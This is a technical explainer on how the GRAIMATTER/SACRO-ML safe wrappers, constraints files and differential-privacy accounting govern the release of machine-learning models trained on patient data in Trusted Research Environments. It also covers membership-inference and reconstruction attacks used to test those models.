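The GRAIMATTER team wrote its safe wrappers so that researchers would not have to set up private training themselves. A researcher creates a SafeDecisionTreeClassifier instead of scikit-learn's DecisionTreeClassifier, and the rest of the code stays almost the same. The safe version inherits its training functions from scikit-learn's class and the privacy checks common to all model types from a class called SafeModel. The team published the software in 2022 as AI-SDC and later renamed it SACRO-ML.

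### From creation to release request

Suppose a researcher creates a safe random forest to predict readmission and leaves every setting at scikit-learn's default. One setting, min_samples_leaf, is the smallest number of training patients allowed at the end of a tree's branch. The default is 1, so a branch can end with Jane alone. The constructor, the code that sets up a new model, compares this value with the TRE's constraints file. The file requires at least 5, so the constructor raises the setting to 5 and prints a warning. SACRO-ML's *Base Class* uses this case as its example.

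The researcher can override the change. DARE UK wanted to allow deliberate choices, provided that the wrapper flags them to the staff who check outputs. The software is therefore more lenient than the instruction that a private optimiser "should always be used".

For neural networks, the wrapper introduced private training at the next stage, when researchers using Keras, TensorFlow's interface for building networks, call compile() to choose the optimiser and the loss. SACRO-ML's *SafeKerasModel* documents a version of compile() that replaced an ordinary optimiser with a differentially private one and supplied the extra settings. Another function, check_epsilon(), calculated ε from the number of records, the batch size and the number of passes through the data, and reported whether it was within the recommended limit. It needed no patient data, so a researcher could run it before training.

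The SVM wrapper, SafeSVC, trains privately inside fit(), the function that trains a scikit-learn model. It uses random features and adds noise to the weights.

After training, fit() saves a copy of the model's settings and contents. The researcher can then call request_release(), which saves the model file and writes a report for TRE staff. In the design described in DARE UK's report, this function checks the settings against the constraints file and the model against the saved copy. Where private training applies, it also reports whether the researcher used the private optimiser and the ε of the training. Finally, it runs LiRA and two worst-case attacks, one for membership and one for attributes. According to the base class documentation, the worst-case attacks run only if the researcher supplies the data for them, so a report can reach TRE staff without any attack results.

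The saved file leaves out the optimiser because someone who had it might be able to resume training and use that to attack the model. This precaution adds little protection if the private optimiser works correctly. Adam's running averages, for instance, are computed from gradients that already contain noise.

### Catching changes after training

A model object stores its settings separately from its trained contents, so a researcher can change the settings without retraining. In an example from DARE UK, someone trains a random forest with unsafe settings and then edits them before requesting the model's release. One of the settings, bootstrap, determines whether each tree trains on a random resample of the patients.

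| Setting | During training | At the release request | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| min_samples_leaf | 2 | 10 | At least 5 |
| bootstrap | False | True | True |

The trees have not changed, and some branches may still describe only two patients. The report records that the current settings are within the recommended ranges. But comparing them with the saved copy reveals both edits, and the report recommends "Do not allow release".

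The wrapper also has to compare the trained contents of the model, such as the trees of a random forest, the support vectors of an SVM or the weights of a network. Otherwise, a researcher could train a private network and then overwrite its weights with those of a non-private one. Each model type stores its contents differently, so programmers have to write a separate comparison for each.

Code that compares the weights of two networks is easy to get wrong. AI-SDC's *Extending SafeModel*, a guide to writing new wrappers, includes a sample function for this with a one-character error. The function reads both sets of weights from the second network, so it compares that network with itself and finds a match whenever the two networks have layers of the same size. A new wrapper that copied the function would fail to detect replaced weights.

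The saved copy also can't show how many models the researcher trained. If someone called fit() fifty times and asked to release the most accurate model, that model would match its saved copy, and the report would give the ε of a single run, which doesn't account for choosing among the fifty.

To remedy this, DARE UK recommends that TRE staff choose the released model's random seed without regard to how well the model performs. The seed is the number from which the software generates all its random draws. The TRE then has to keep the seed secret, because anyone who knows it can regenerate the noise. Keeping it secret conflicts with another of the report's recommendations, that researchers list their random seeds in the model's documentation so that others can reproduce the results. Before releasing a private model, TRE staff would have to remove the seed from its documentation.

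### The constraints file

The constraints file, called rules.json, is a text file that both people and software can read. It lists the rules for each model type. A rule consists of a parameter, an operator and a value, and the operator can require a minimum, a maximum, an exact value or a type of value, such as a whole number. Rules can be joined with "and" or "or". DARE UK's report prints an extract:

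| Model type | Rules in the extract |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | min_samples_leaf is a whole number; min_samples_leaf is at least 5 |
| Random forest | bootstrap is True and min_samples_leaf is at least 5 |
| SVM | At least 1,000 random vectors; C at least 1; gamma at least 0.1; a value for ε |

The rules for trees make sense and resemble the old practice of withholding any statistic on fewer than five people. The SVM rules are odder. They set a minimum gamma of 0.1, which allows 3 and excludes anything below 0.1, but in the team's example the Member of Parliament's record stood out when gamma was 3 and not when it was 0.1.

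Private training limits the leak whatever the value of gamma, so the minimum for C is the more serious problem. If SafeSVC passes C to scikit-learn unchanged, a private SVM trained on 10,000 patients needs a C of around 0.01 to keep the noise manageable. The minimum would rule out this value and push the researcher towards a setting at which noise overwhelms the predictions. The extract is only an illustration, and a TRE can correct such values without changing any code.

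### Reasons for putting the rules in software

This ease of correction is one of DARE UK's main arguments for wrappers. Researchers need to learn only once that some settings make a model unsafe, but the list of unsafe settings changes as research continues, and they can't be expected to remember it. If the settings are in a central file, TRE administrators can change a value there and every wrapper will apply it, so the TRE doesn't have to keep updating its training course and reteaching the same people. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* makes the same argument.

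*SACRO* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2023) describes the project that took over the software and also built tools for checking ordinary tables and regressions. The team kept the software separate from the file that records how much risk a particular TRE will accept, so that the tools would work in TREs with different rules. The wrappers contain no personal data, so TREs can share them freely.

Wrappers also save time. A researcher learns about an unsafe setting before spending hours on training, and TRE staff receive the attack results with the release request. DARE UK recommended only that TREs encourage the use of wrappers, and hoped that faster approval would persuade reluctant researchers. If a researcher calls scikit-learn directly, none of the checks run and staff have to read the training code themselves, though DARE UK recommends that they do this even when researchers use the wrappers.

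Central rules also have a drawback, since a wrong value in the file affects every project at once. DARE UK tells TREs to schedule checks that the file is up to date, as they would for any other software.

### What SACRO-ML still trains privately

In October 2023 the package had wrappers for decision trees, random forests, SVMs and Keras networks. The SVM and Keras wrappers covered both examples in the original recommendation. In 2025, with version 1.2.3, the developers removed the Keras wrapper and all support for TensorFlow Privacy. They gave no reason in the release notes, which are reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of sacro-ml*.

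The next version, 1.3.0, added support for PyTorch, the other widely used framework for neural networks, but only for the "target model", the model that the simulated attacks examine. TRE staff could now attack a PyTorch network, but the package did not train one privately. After the removal, SACRO-ML's *Python Module Index* lists wrappers only for decision trees, random forests and SVMs.

SafeSVC remained in use, and the release notes for version 1.4.3 in January 2026 include a small fix to the private SVM's intercept (SACRO-ML, 2026). Rubinstein and colleagues' formula adds noise to the weights but does not address an intercept. If the wrapper takes the intercept from scikit-learn and releases it without noise, the stated ε does not cover it, because it is an exact result of training on the patients' data.

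SafeSVC's predict_proba() function raises a similar concern. The usual way to turn SVM scores into probabilities is to fit a second, very small model to the scores and outcomes of training patients. To protect those patients, this second fit needs its own noise or data from people outside the training set.

SACRO-ML version 2.0.1 followed in September 2026. Its description on the Python Package Index still advertises "differential privacy optimisers where available", but doesn't name a wrapper that uses one. Neural networks no longer have a private default. On the published record, the package supplies private training only for SVMs, and a researcher gets it only by choosing SafeSVC.

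The package's emphasis has moved from preventing leaks to measuring them. The quick-start example for version 2.0.1 trains an ordinary random forest with min_samples_leaf set to 1, which the safe wrapper would raise to 5, and then runs LiRA against it with 100 shadow models. This is a sensible way to demonstrate an attack. For neural networks, though, the shift gives TREs a test for leakage in place of the bound they used to have. The package's documentation also advises careful consideration before using the attacks on deep learning models, and it rates many of these models as at high risk of containing training data.

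### The libraries that remain

A TRE that wants neural networks to be trained privately by default now has to write a wrapper around a general-purpose library. The three best known are TensorFlow Privacy and JAX Privacy, both from Google, and Opacus, which Meta developed for PyTorch.

TensorFlow Privacy looks like the weakest choice for new work. Google released version 0.9.0 in February 2024, and that was still the current version when SACRO-ML dropped the library more than a year later. Meta was still extending Opacus in 2025, when it added support for models too large for a single graphics processor. Google released version 1.0 of JAX Privacy in November 2025 and was maintaining its documentation in 2026. Researchers with Keras models can keep them, because Keras also runs on JAX. JAX Privacy's *Source code for jax_privacy.keras_api* includes an example that makes a small Keras model private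 in a few lines.

The newer interfaces suit a central constraints file better because they accept ε as an input. TensorFlow Privacy's optimisers, such as *tf_privacy.DPKerasAdamOptimizer*, have no setting for it. JAX Privacy's *jax_privacy.keras_api.DPKerasConfig* takes ε along with δ, the number of records, the batch size and the number of steps, and Opacus can calculate the noise multiplier from a target ε. A wrapper could therefore read the TRE's ε from the constraints file and pass it to either library.

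JAX Privacy and Opacus both leave some protections off by default. JAX Privacy's Keras settings leave off independent random sampling of batches. Opacus samples batches this way by default but leaves off its secure mode, which protects the noise. A wrapper that only switches on the private optimiser would inherit these defaults.

### When the stated ε is wrong

The most common problem is training on shuffled data but calculating ε as if batches were sampled independently. Chua, Ghazi and colleagues constructed a dataset that shows how large the error can be. Training makes one pass through the data in 10,000 batches, with a noise multiplier of 0.4. Jane's clipped gradient has length R, the clipping norm, and all the other patients' clipped gradients are its exact opposite. The attacker has to distinguish this dataset from one in which a blank record with a gradient of zero replaces Jane's.

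Each shuffled batch has the same number of places. The batch that holds the blank therefore has one opposing gradient fewer than the rest, and its sum is higher by R. If Jane is there instead, the sum is higher by 2R. With Jane in the data, the chance that at least one noisy sum is more than 2.18R above the normal level is about 33%. With the blank it is about 0.18%. At ε = 4, the definition allows the first probability to be 54.6 times the second, plus δ, so

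δ ≥ 0.33 − 54.6 × 0.0018 ≈ 0.23

Independent sampling with the same noise needs a δ of only about 0.00001. The number of other patients in a batch then doesn't depend on whether Jane is in it, so the attacker can't use that number to detect her. If δ has to stay at 0.00001, ε is about 4 with independent sampling and at least 13 with shuffling. ε would also be 13 if the attacker knew which batch she was in, so shuffling gives her no protection in this case.

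No hospital has data like this, and the error is not always so large. In *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, Annamalai and colleagues (2024) simulated attacks on shuffled training and found true values of ε up to four times the stated ones. The gap depended on the settings and on what the attacker could see. But the guarantee is supposed to hold for every dataset, so the stated ε is wrong even where nobody can exploit the difference.

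The best fix is to sample independently. A researcher whose software can only shuffle can instead report the ε for an attacker who knows the batches. That figure is valid but can be many times higher. SACRO-ML's old Keras wrapper may have had the same fault, because the ordinary Keras fit() function shuffles by default.

Ordinary coding errors can be just as serious. In *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022), Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues audited the published code for a new private training method by training many models with and without one chosen record. The developers had stated an ε of 0.21, which means that including the record should change the probability of a given result by a factor of at most 1.23. The audit showed with near certainty that ε was at least 2.79, which corresponds to a factor of 16. The model trained normally, and the only warning sign a user might have noticed in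 the results was that its accuracy was too high for so small an ε.

A TRE can reduce this risk by using a widely reviewed library instead of code that a researcher wrote for one project, and by auditing its wrapper before making it the default. It should repeat the audit after updates. An audit can prove that an implementation is faulty, but not that it is correct.

The third fault is in how the software generates noise. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the noise can take only certain values, and the textbook method of drawing Laplace noise leaves irregular gaps between them. In the readmissions example, adding noise to 137, the true count with Jane, can produce some numbers that adding noise to 136, the count without her, cannot. If the published figure is one of these numbers, an attacker who knows about everyone else can be certain that Jane is in the data, whatever ε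 the software reports.

Mironov (2012), in *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits for Differential Privacy*, found this flaw in all four general-purpose differential privacy systems then publicly available. His fix rounds the noisy result to a coarser grid, so the last digits no longer reveal the true count.

Gaussian noise has the same weakness. In *Are We There Yet?*, Jin, McMurtry and colleagues (2022) exploited it in several systems, with a success rate of up to 92.56% against DP-SGD. The secure mode in Opacus makes the attack much harder by adding four draws of noise together and halving the total. This leaves the standard deviation unchanged, but the attacker has to work out four draws instead of one. The mode also uses a cryptographically secure random number generator, so nobody can predict the noise from earlier draws.

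The danger is probably smaller for a network when the TRE releases only the finished weights, because each weight mixes the noise from thousands of steps. A private SVM is more exposed because its released weights are the exact weights plus a single draw of Laplace noise, the case Mironov studied. A wrapper such as SafeSVC therefore needs rounding or an equivalent protection.

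## Using one epsilon for every model type

A private optimiser needs a value of ε, and DARE UK suggested that each TRE define it once, in the constraints file. One value can apply to every type of model because the definition of differential privacy doesn't depend on model type. It compares how likely each output is with and without Jane's record, and the output can be an SVM's weights, a network's weights or a noisy count. At ε = 2 and δ = 0, her record can make any output at most 7.4 times as likely, whatever model the researcher trained.

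Unlike epsilon, most rules in the file can't be used for every model type. For example, a minimum of five patients at the end of a branch can't be applied to a neural network, and a rule about gamma can't be applied to a decision tree.

### What a TRE gains from a single value

If every model type uses the same epsilon, a data governance committee has to debate the value only once, and administrators can tighten it for every private wrapper by editing one line. A single value also stops researchers from choosing a model type for its looser limit. If the limit were 2 for networks and 10 for SVMs, someone whose network was too inaccurate could switch to an SVM.

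The file also fixes ε before anyone has seen results. Suppose a researcher trains at ε = 1, finds the model inaccurate, and moves to ε = 5. The choice of 5 depends on the patients' data, and the stated guarantee doesn't cover that choice. DARE UK recommends specifying the level of privacy before the analysis begins. Its recommendation covers only synthetic data generators, which are models that produce artificial patient data, but the same reasoning applies to classifiers.

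However, the report also contains an argument against a single value. It warns that the noise needed for acceptable privacy "typically leads to an unacceptable compromise in accuracy", and that TRE staff and researchers generally have to settle the trade-off between privacy and accuracy case by case. A study of 500 patients and a study of 500,000 can't sensibly share the same target ε, but they can share the same maximum. The larger study can choose a smaller ε, and the smaller one can apply for an exception or not release its model.

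The setting also covers only models with a private training method. Of the wrappers listed in SACRO-ML's *Safemodel* (2025), only the one for SVMs has an ε. A forest with at least five patients at the end of each branch satisfies the file's rules but has no finite ε.

### From epsilon to noise

For a private SVM, ε sets the noise directly. SACRO-ML's *SafeSVC* takes ε as a setting called eps, and in Rubinstein and colleagues' formula the scale of the noise is proportional to 1/ε, so halving ε doubles the noise.

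In DP-SGD, ε is calculated from several other settings. Suppose a network trains on data from 10,000 patients in random batches of 100, with 100 passes through the data, a noise multiplier of 2.5 and δ = 0.00001. This gives an ε of about 2. The table shows how ε changes when only one setting changes, based on the approximation for small random batches.

| Change | Approximate ε |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0 |
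| Noise multiplier of 5 | 1.0 |
| 200 passes through the data | 2.9 |
| Batches of 200 | 2.9 |
| Only 1,000 patients | 7 |

Because a wrapper can't copy ε from the constraints file into the optimiser, it has to either search for the noise multiplier that gives that ε, as newer libraries do, or let the researcher choose the settings and check the ε they give. SACRO-ML's old Keras wrapper used the second method. Its check_epsilon() function took the number of records, the batch size and the number of passes through the data, and, according to SACRO-ML, returned a yes or no with a message. A researcher who got a no could change a setting and try again before training.

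Searching for the noise is the better design for a shared limit, because the researcher doesn't have to understand how the settings interact. Either way, the wrapper should calculate ε again when the researcher requests a release, because calling fit() a second time in Keras continues training from the current weights. Two calls of 100 passes each would bring ε to 2.9, but a check before each call would give 2 both times.

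### What else has to match

Two models with ε = 2 have the same guarantee only if they also use the same δ, privacy unit, definition of neighbours and valid accounting method.

The ε of a training run depends on the chosen δ. In full-batch training, every step uses every patient. For 100 such steps with a noise multiplier of 25, the full-batch formula gives ε = 2.0 at δ = 0.00001, 1.6 at δ = 0.001 and 2.5 at δ = 0.00000001. If the file limits only ε, a researcher can get under the limit by raising δ instead of adding noise. With 10,000 patients, δ should be well below 0.0001, so 0.001 would be far too large.

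GRAIMATTER's sample rules for SVMs have no entry for δ. SafeSVC doesn't need one if it uses Laplace noise, because δ is then zero. A neural network does need a value for δ, but check_epsilon() didn't take δ as an argument, so the wrapper had to get it from somewhere else.

The privacy unit and the definition of neighbours can make a larger difference. Suppose a TRE sets ε to 2 and releases an SVM and a neural network trained on the same hospital admissions. Each library has its own conventions for the privacy unit and neighbours, and one patient, Jane, was admitted three times.

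| | SVM | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Stated ε | 2 | 2 |
| δ | 0 | 0.00001 |
| Privacy unit | One admission | One patient |
| Neighbours | Replace one | Add or remove one |
| ε for replacing Jane with another patient | 6 | 4 |
| δ for replacing Jane with another patient | 0 | 0.00008 |

For the SVM, replacing Jane means replacing three admissions, which multiplies ε by three. For the network, it means removing one patient and adding another, which doubles ε. It also multiplies δ by 1 + e², or about 8.4, because the δ from one change is multiplied by e² before the δ from the other is added. The limits on the probability ratio are 403 for the SVM and 55 for the network, even though both models comply with the same line in the constraints file. If Jane had been admitted ten times, the SVM's ε would be 20 and the network's would still be 4.

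A TRE can convert a guarantee under the add-or-remove definition of neighbours into a replace-one guarantee by doubling ε, but no fixed rule converts a replace-one guarantee back. For example, a procedure that publishes the exact number of patients is perfectly private under replace-one, because replacing a patient never changes the number, but it has no finite ε under add-or-remove. To get an add-or-remove guarantee for a method that has only a replace-one guarantee, the TRE has to return to the proof for that method.

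Some software already keeps these choices separate. The private covariance function in the R package DPpack has one argument each for eps, δ and the type of neighbours (Giddens, 2024, *Differentially Private Statistical Analysis and Machine Learning*). The type of neighbours defaults to "bounded", the usual name for replace-one. A constraints file could have the same entries.

Accounting methods differ in how tightly they bound the privacy loss. For the full-batch run above, the formula gives an ε of 2.0, while an exact calculation for Gaussian noise gives 1.56 at the same δ. Both are valid upper bounds, but a researcher whose software uses the exact calculation would meet a TRE limit of 2 with less noise than one whose software uses the formula.

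An invalid calculation is a worse problem, because it makes ε look smaller than it is. TensorFlow says its deprecated accounting function assumes independent random batches, which are "rarely used in practice". It directs most users to a newer function that reports the guarantee with its context. A TRE should ask for the same information with every model, since ε alone isn't enough to compare two releases.

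Even when all four conventions match, models with the same ε can have very different levels of protection. At ε = 2 and δ = 0, the definition allows an attacker who starts with even odds to correctly identify which of two neighbouring datasets was used up to 88% of the time. The limit is 58% for the full-batch network above, and about 51% for a private SVM that uses Rubinstein and colleagues' noise with ε = 2 and 1,000 random vectors.

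The SVM does so well against attacks because its Laplace noise has to cover the worst possible sum of changes across 2,000 weights. This requires a lot of noise, which lowers the SVM's accuracy, and an attacker can almost never use all of the privacy loss that ε allows. A TRE that wants to treat the two model types fairly should limit ε and δ together and let SVMs use Gaussian noise, which can be far smaller for nearly the same ε.

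### A minimum where there should be a maximum

A more basic problem is that GRAIMATTER's sample constraints file requires ε to be at least 10 for SVMs, because its rule for eps uses the operator "min" with the value 10. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy, so a privacy limit has to be a maximum.

The consultation draft and the final report print the same mistaken rule. Yet DARE UK correctly explains in its main text that a lower ε is more private. It also states that theoretical bounds on leakage are available only for ε below 1, a range its own sample rule would exclude.

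If the software applied this rule literally, it would weaken the protection that careful researchers had chosen. It would raise an SVM's ε from 1 to 10, just as SACRO-ML raises a random forest's min_samples_leaf to the minimum. This would cut the noise to a tenth and raise the limit on the probability ratio from 2.72 to about 22,000. A researcher who asked for ε = 100 would get no warning.

A minimum epsilon could even let through a model trained without differential privacy. In the R package DPpack, setting eps to infinity turns differential privacy off, and infinity satisfies a minimum of 10. DARE UK encouraged the community to write wrappers for R, so somebody could well combine DPpack with a copy of the sample rule.

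The error is hard to notice in SafeSVC because the default eps is exactly 10, which passes whether the rule is a minimum or a maximum. The problem appears only when someone chooses a different value. SACRO-ML's documentation for the class lists the default but not whether the rule is a minimum or a maximum. For the old Keras wrapper, it describes a function that checks whether ε is "sufficient", which is ambiguous.

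A TRE can test its installed version by creating one SafeSVC with eps = 1 and another with eps = 100, then calling preliminary_check() on both. If only the first produces a warning about eps, the rule is reversed. Administrators should also check the operator in rules.json, because a TRE may have its own copy.

Rubinstein and colleagues use ε for accuracy and β for privacy, which may have added to the confusion, but there is no evidence that this notation led to the rule. All four SVM rules in the extract are minimums, so a copying error is just as plausible.

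A minimum ε could be useful as a warning that a model will be too noisy. That would be a rule about accuracy, so the wrapper shouldn't report an ε below the minimum as a disclosure risk.

The extract also doesn't follow the report's advice. It places eps inside the SVM rules block, so a network would need a second entry, and administrators could update one and forget the other. A shared setting needs its own block that every private wrapper reads. That block should contain maximum values for ε and δ, along with the privacy unit and the definition of neighbours.

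### Several models from the same patients

Limiting ε for each model doesn't limit the total that a TRE releases about each patient. Suppose researchers train one model to predict readmission, another to predict death in hospital and a third to predict length of stay, all on the same patients and all with ε = 2. Each model complies with the constraints file, but under basic composition their total ε is 6, so the limit on the probability ratio rises from 7.4 for one model to 403 for all three.

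The total can be smaller if the TRE keeps better records. If all three models are networks like the one in the full-batch example, adding up their Rényi divergences gives a total ε of about 3.6 at δ = 0.00001. TRE staff need each network's noise multiplier, batch size and number of steps to calculate this, because they can't work it out from reports that give only ε = 2 for each network.

The difference grows with the number of releases. If a TRE wants to keep the total ε at 6 over 30 models, basic composition allows each model an ε of only 0.2. With the Rényi calculation, 30 such networks could each have an ε of about 1. A TRE that expects to release many models should therefore store the full privacy details of each model from the start.

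It also has to keep the account for the patients or the underlying database, rather than a separate budget for each project. Jane's records may be in extracts for five projects whose researchers don't know about the other projects, and separate budgets would not reflect this overlap. Even an account for the patients or database would leave out releases by another TRE that holds data on the same people.

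Training each model on a separate group of patients keeps the total ε for each patient lower. If Jane is in only one of three groups, her record affects only one of the three models, and her total ε is 2. DARE UK considered this approach for projects that release both a synthetic data generator and a classifier, but was still investigating whether to recommend it. Each model has fewer patients to learn from, so the same ε reduces its accuracy more.

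One released file can also contain several models. An ensemble combines the predictions of many models, for example by averaging them. If ten networks trained on the same patients each have ε = 2, an ensemble of them has a total ε of 20 under basic composition. DARE UK warns that safe base models can create an unsafe ensemble, and here the reason is that the ε values add up. The same applies to a classifier for six diseases that consists of six separate SVMs. The ε in the constraints file therefore has to apply to the whole release.

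A strict total eventually runs out, and the TRE then has to stop releasing models trained on those patients or accept a larger total. It could start a new budget every year, but the guarantee would then cover only one year's releases, and privacy losses would still add up across years for anyone who kept the old models. DARE UK's sample file has no entry for a total, so it doesn't address this choice.

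### Choosing among private models

Researchers usually train many models and release the best one. Choosing among them can undo the protection even if every training run is differentially private.

For example, suppose the true count of readmitted patients is 137, and someone draws fifty noisy counts, each with ε = 1, and publishes the one closest to the true count. Each draw has the correct noise, but choosing the closest removes nearly all of it. On average, the published figure will be only 0.02 away from the truth, and the chance that it is more than 0.5 away is about one in 70 billion. An attacker who knows that the count must be either 136 or 137 can therefore round the figure to find out whether Jane is included.

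DARE UK's example of choosing the private model closest to a non-private one is the same problem with more numbers. If the researcher instead chose by looking only at the fifty models, without going back to the data, basic composition would still give a bound of fifty times the ε of each run, or 100 for runs with ε = 2.

DARE UK's remedy is for TRE staff to choose the random seed without regard to performance. The researcher would hand over the finished training code, and staff would run it once with a new seed and release the resulting model, even if it was less accurate than the researcher had hoped. DARE UK separately recommends storing a snapshot of the training software for audits, which would also help staff with this final run. They could keep the seed with the snapshot inside the TRE, where only auditors and staff could use it.

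Using a new seed for the final run deals with lucky draws of noise, but not with how the training settings were chosen. If the researcher picked the learning rate because it worked best on these patients, the final run still reflects that choice.

Checks before release can also become a form of selection if staff attack each private model, reject it when the attack succeeds, and ask for another. Whether a model passes depends on the training data, so the ε of a single run no longer describes the whole procedure. The leak from one pass-or-fail decision is probably small and doesn't justify skipping the attacks. But staff should record rejected models and avoid training new ones over and over until one happens to pass.

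### The cost of tuning

Tuning means trying different hyperparameters and keeping the ones that work best. Suppose a researcher compares 20 combinations of C and gamma for a private SVM, with a total ε of 2. If every run uses all the patients, basic composition leaves an ε of 0.1 for each run. The released SVM then has 20 times as much noise as it would without tuning. Dividing the patients among the runs, as Chaudhuri and colleagues do, avoids splitting ε but leaves each run with a twentieth of the patients.

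Liu and Talwar found a method with a smaller total ε, in which the number of runs is random. Each run picks a combination at random, trains a private model, and gives it a private score, such as a noisy count of its correct predictions. The software then either stops, with a fixed probability γ (unrelated to the SVM's gamma), or starts another run. When it stops, it releases the model with the highest score so far and keeps everything else secret. If training and scoring together have a privacy loss of ε in each run, and δ is zero, the whole search has a privacy loss of only 3ε, however many runs there were.

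The proof is short. Let p be the probability that a single run produces a particular model m, a the probability that it produces a better-scoring one, and b = a + p. Adding up over every possible number of runs gives the probability that the software releases m:

γ · p / [(γ + (1 − γ) · a) · (γ + (1 − γ) · b)]

Adding or removing Jane's record changes p, a and b each by a factor of at most e^ε. The numerator and the two brackets therefore each change by at most that factor, so the whole expression changes by a factor of at most e^(3ε).

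For a total ε of 2, each run can now have an ε of about 0.67, so the final SVM needs about three times as much noise as an untuned one, instead of 20 times. The noisy score also uses part of the total. With γ = 0.05, the software does 20 runs on average, but there is a 14% chance that it stops within the first three and misses the good settings. Searching again would add another 3ε to the total. Networks trained with DP-SGD need a more complicated calculation because their δ is above zero.

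Tuning uses none of the patients' privacy budget if researchers choose settings on a public health dataset or reuse settings from published work on other patients. This works best when the other data are similar in size and type, because good settings for private training depend on the number of records.

If no suitable public data exist, the researcher could use part of the privacy budget to train a private synthetic data generator and tune on its output. Tuning on these artificial patients is post-processing, so the researcher can try as many settings as they like. If the generator gets an ε of 0.5 and the final SVM gets 1.5, the SVM needs only a third more noise than it would with the full 2. However, DARE UK expects models trained on synthetic data to do worse on real data, and settings that suit artificial patients may not suit real ones.

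Whichever method a project uses, the ε stated in its release request should account for tuning. A wrapper that records only the final call to fit() can't ensure this by itself. It would have to log every training run on the data, or TRE staff would have to ask the researcher how they chose the settings.

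## What protection a given epsilon buys

The risk at a given ε depends on what an attacker wants to find out and what they already know. With ε = 2, an attacker might learn almost nothing from the model about someone in the training data, or might become fairly sure of something about them. Once the attacker's goal and prior knowledge are fixed, ε and δ limit how well any attack can work.

### From epsilon to certainty

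Suppose an attacker wants to know whether Jane's record was in the training data, and thinks before seeing the model that the chance is even. With δ = 0, her record makes any given model at most e^ε times as likely. By Bayes' rule, the attacker can multiply the starting odds of 1 to 1 by at most that factor, so their certainty that she was in the data can't rise above

e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

An attacker who starts with a 1% suspicion has odds of 1 to 99, and can multiply those by the same factor.

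For an attack on many people at once, the more useful limit is on the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. Let S in the definition of differential privacy be the set of models that would make the attacker call Jane a member. The two probabilities in the definition are then the attacker's chance of being right about her when her record is in the data and of being wrong when it isn't:

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε · false-positive rate + δ

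The table gives both kinds of limit for δ = 0.

| ε | Highest certainty, starting from 50% | Highest certainty, starting from 1% | Most members found at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 88% | 6.9% | 0.74% |
| 3 | 95% | 17% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 60% | 15% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.6% | 99.995% |

At ε = 10 the inequality above gives a limit of more than 100%, so the figure in the table comes from applying the definition to the models that would make the attacker call her a non-member. If the hospital trained on 10,000 patients, an attack with this false-positive rate could find on average at most 27 of them at ε = 1, about 1,480 at ε = 5, and practically all at ε = 10.

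A δ of 0.00001 adds only a thousandth of a percentage point to the last column. It weakens the guarantees in the other two columns, because a few models that training is very unlikely to produce may now let the attacker be certain about Jane. The guarantee still limits how often the attacker guesses correctly over many training runs.

Some procedures reach these limits, such as randomised response, an old survey technique. Each person answers a yes-or-no question truthfully with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and lies otherwise, so anyone who reads an answer gets exactly the certainty in the table. Attacks on DP-SGD stay well below the limits. With full batches, the best possible membership attack must distinguish two bell curves whose centres are √T/σ standard deviations apart, where T is the number of steps and σ is the noise multiplier. For 100 steps with σ = 5, the distance is 2, and exact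 accounting gives ε = 10 at δ = 0.00001. The attacker is then right 84% of the time when members and non-members are equally likely, and finds 14% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate. At ε = 1, these figures fall to 55% and 0.24%.

So a network with ε = 10 is much safer than the last row suggests. But 14% of 10,000 patients is still about 1,400 people, and no TRE would accept that if it thought the attack was realistic.

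### Limits above an epsilon of 1

GRAIMATTER's final report tells trusted research environments (TREs) that theoretical bounds on leakage from machine-learning models exist only for ε below 1, and that these bounds are not tight. Above 1, it describes the protection as empirical, meaning that TREs have to rely on attack tests.

Taken literally, this is wrong, since every row of the table follows from the definition and the definition holds for any ε. The likely source of the claim is an older bound on the attacker's advantage, which is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. That bound is e^ε − 1. An advantage can't exceed 1 anyway, and e^ε − 1 reaches 1 at ε = 0.69, so beyond that point the bound is useless. A better one follows from the same definition:

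advantage ≤ (e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1)

This is 0.46 at ε = 1 and 0.91 at ε = 3, and it never reaches 1.

At ε = 10, however, the bound on membership inference is 0.9999, which rules out almost nothing. The team was therefore right in practice about the value in its own sample constraints file. The complaint that the bound is loose is only partly fair. Randomised response reaches it exactly, though the full-batch figures show how far below it DP-SGD stays.

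Other attacks have bounds that are still informative at ε = 10, derived in two papers published around the time of the GRAIMATTER project and soon after it.

### Rebuilding a whole record

Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, consider an attacker who has the released model, knows how the hospital trained it, and knows every training record except Jane's. The attacker wants to reconstruct her record. DARE UK's explanation of differential privacy assumes a similarly well-informed attacker.

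This attacker can recover Jane's data from a logistic regression trained without noise using only arithmetic. At the minimum of the loss, all the patients' gradients add up to zero, so Jane's gradient must be the negative of the sum of the 9,999 known patients' gradients, which the attacker can calculate. In logistic regression, a patient's gradient is p − y for the intercept and (p − y) times the measurement for each weight, where p is the predicted probability and y the outcome. Suppose Jane's gradient is −0.8 for the intercept, −56 for age and −72 for heart rate. Dividing the other two values by −0.8 gives an age of 70 and a heart rate of 90. Because p − y is negative, y must be 1, so she was readmitted.

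Neural networks have no such shortcut, so Balle and colleagues trained many shadow models, each on the known records plus one substitute for the missing record. They then trained another network to reconstruct the missing record from a model's weights. This network produced recognisable copies of training images from ordinary classifiers of handwritten digits and small photographs. An attacker who could see only the classifier's outputs did nearly as well as one who had the weights.

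The attack depended on knowing the random weights from which training started. Without that knowledge it failed, even after the team trained it on 5 million shadow models. If a hospital fine-tunes a public model, an attacker can get this information, because anyone can download the starting weights.

Private training stopped the attack on the digits even at large values of ε, with negligible loss of accuracy. At stronger privacy levels, the attack produced convincing digits that looked nothing like the real training digits.

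### Why reconstruction is harder

In membership inference there are two possible answers, and a guess is right half the time. To rebuild a record, the attacker has to pick the right one out of many, so the same multiplication of the odds starts from a much lower chance. If κ is the chance of success for someone who never sees the model, Balle and colleagues prove that with δ = 0 nobody who does see it can succeed with a probability above

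κ · e^ε

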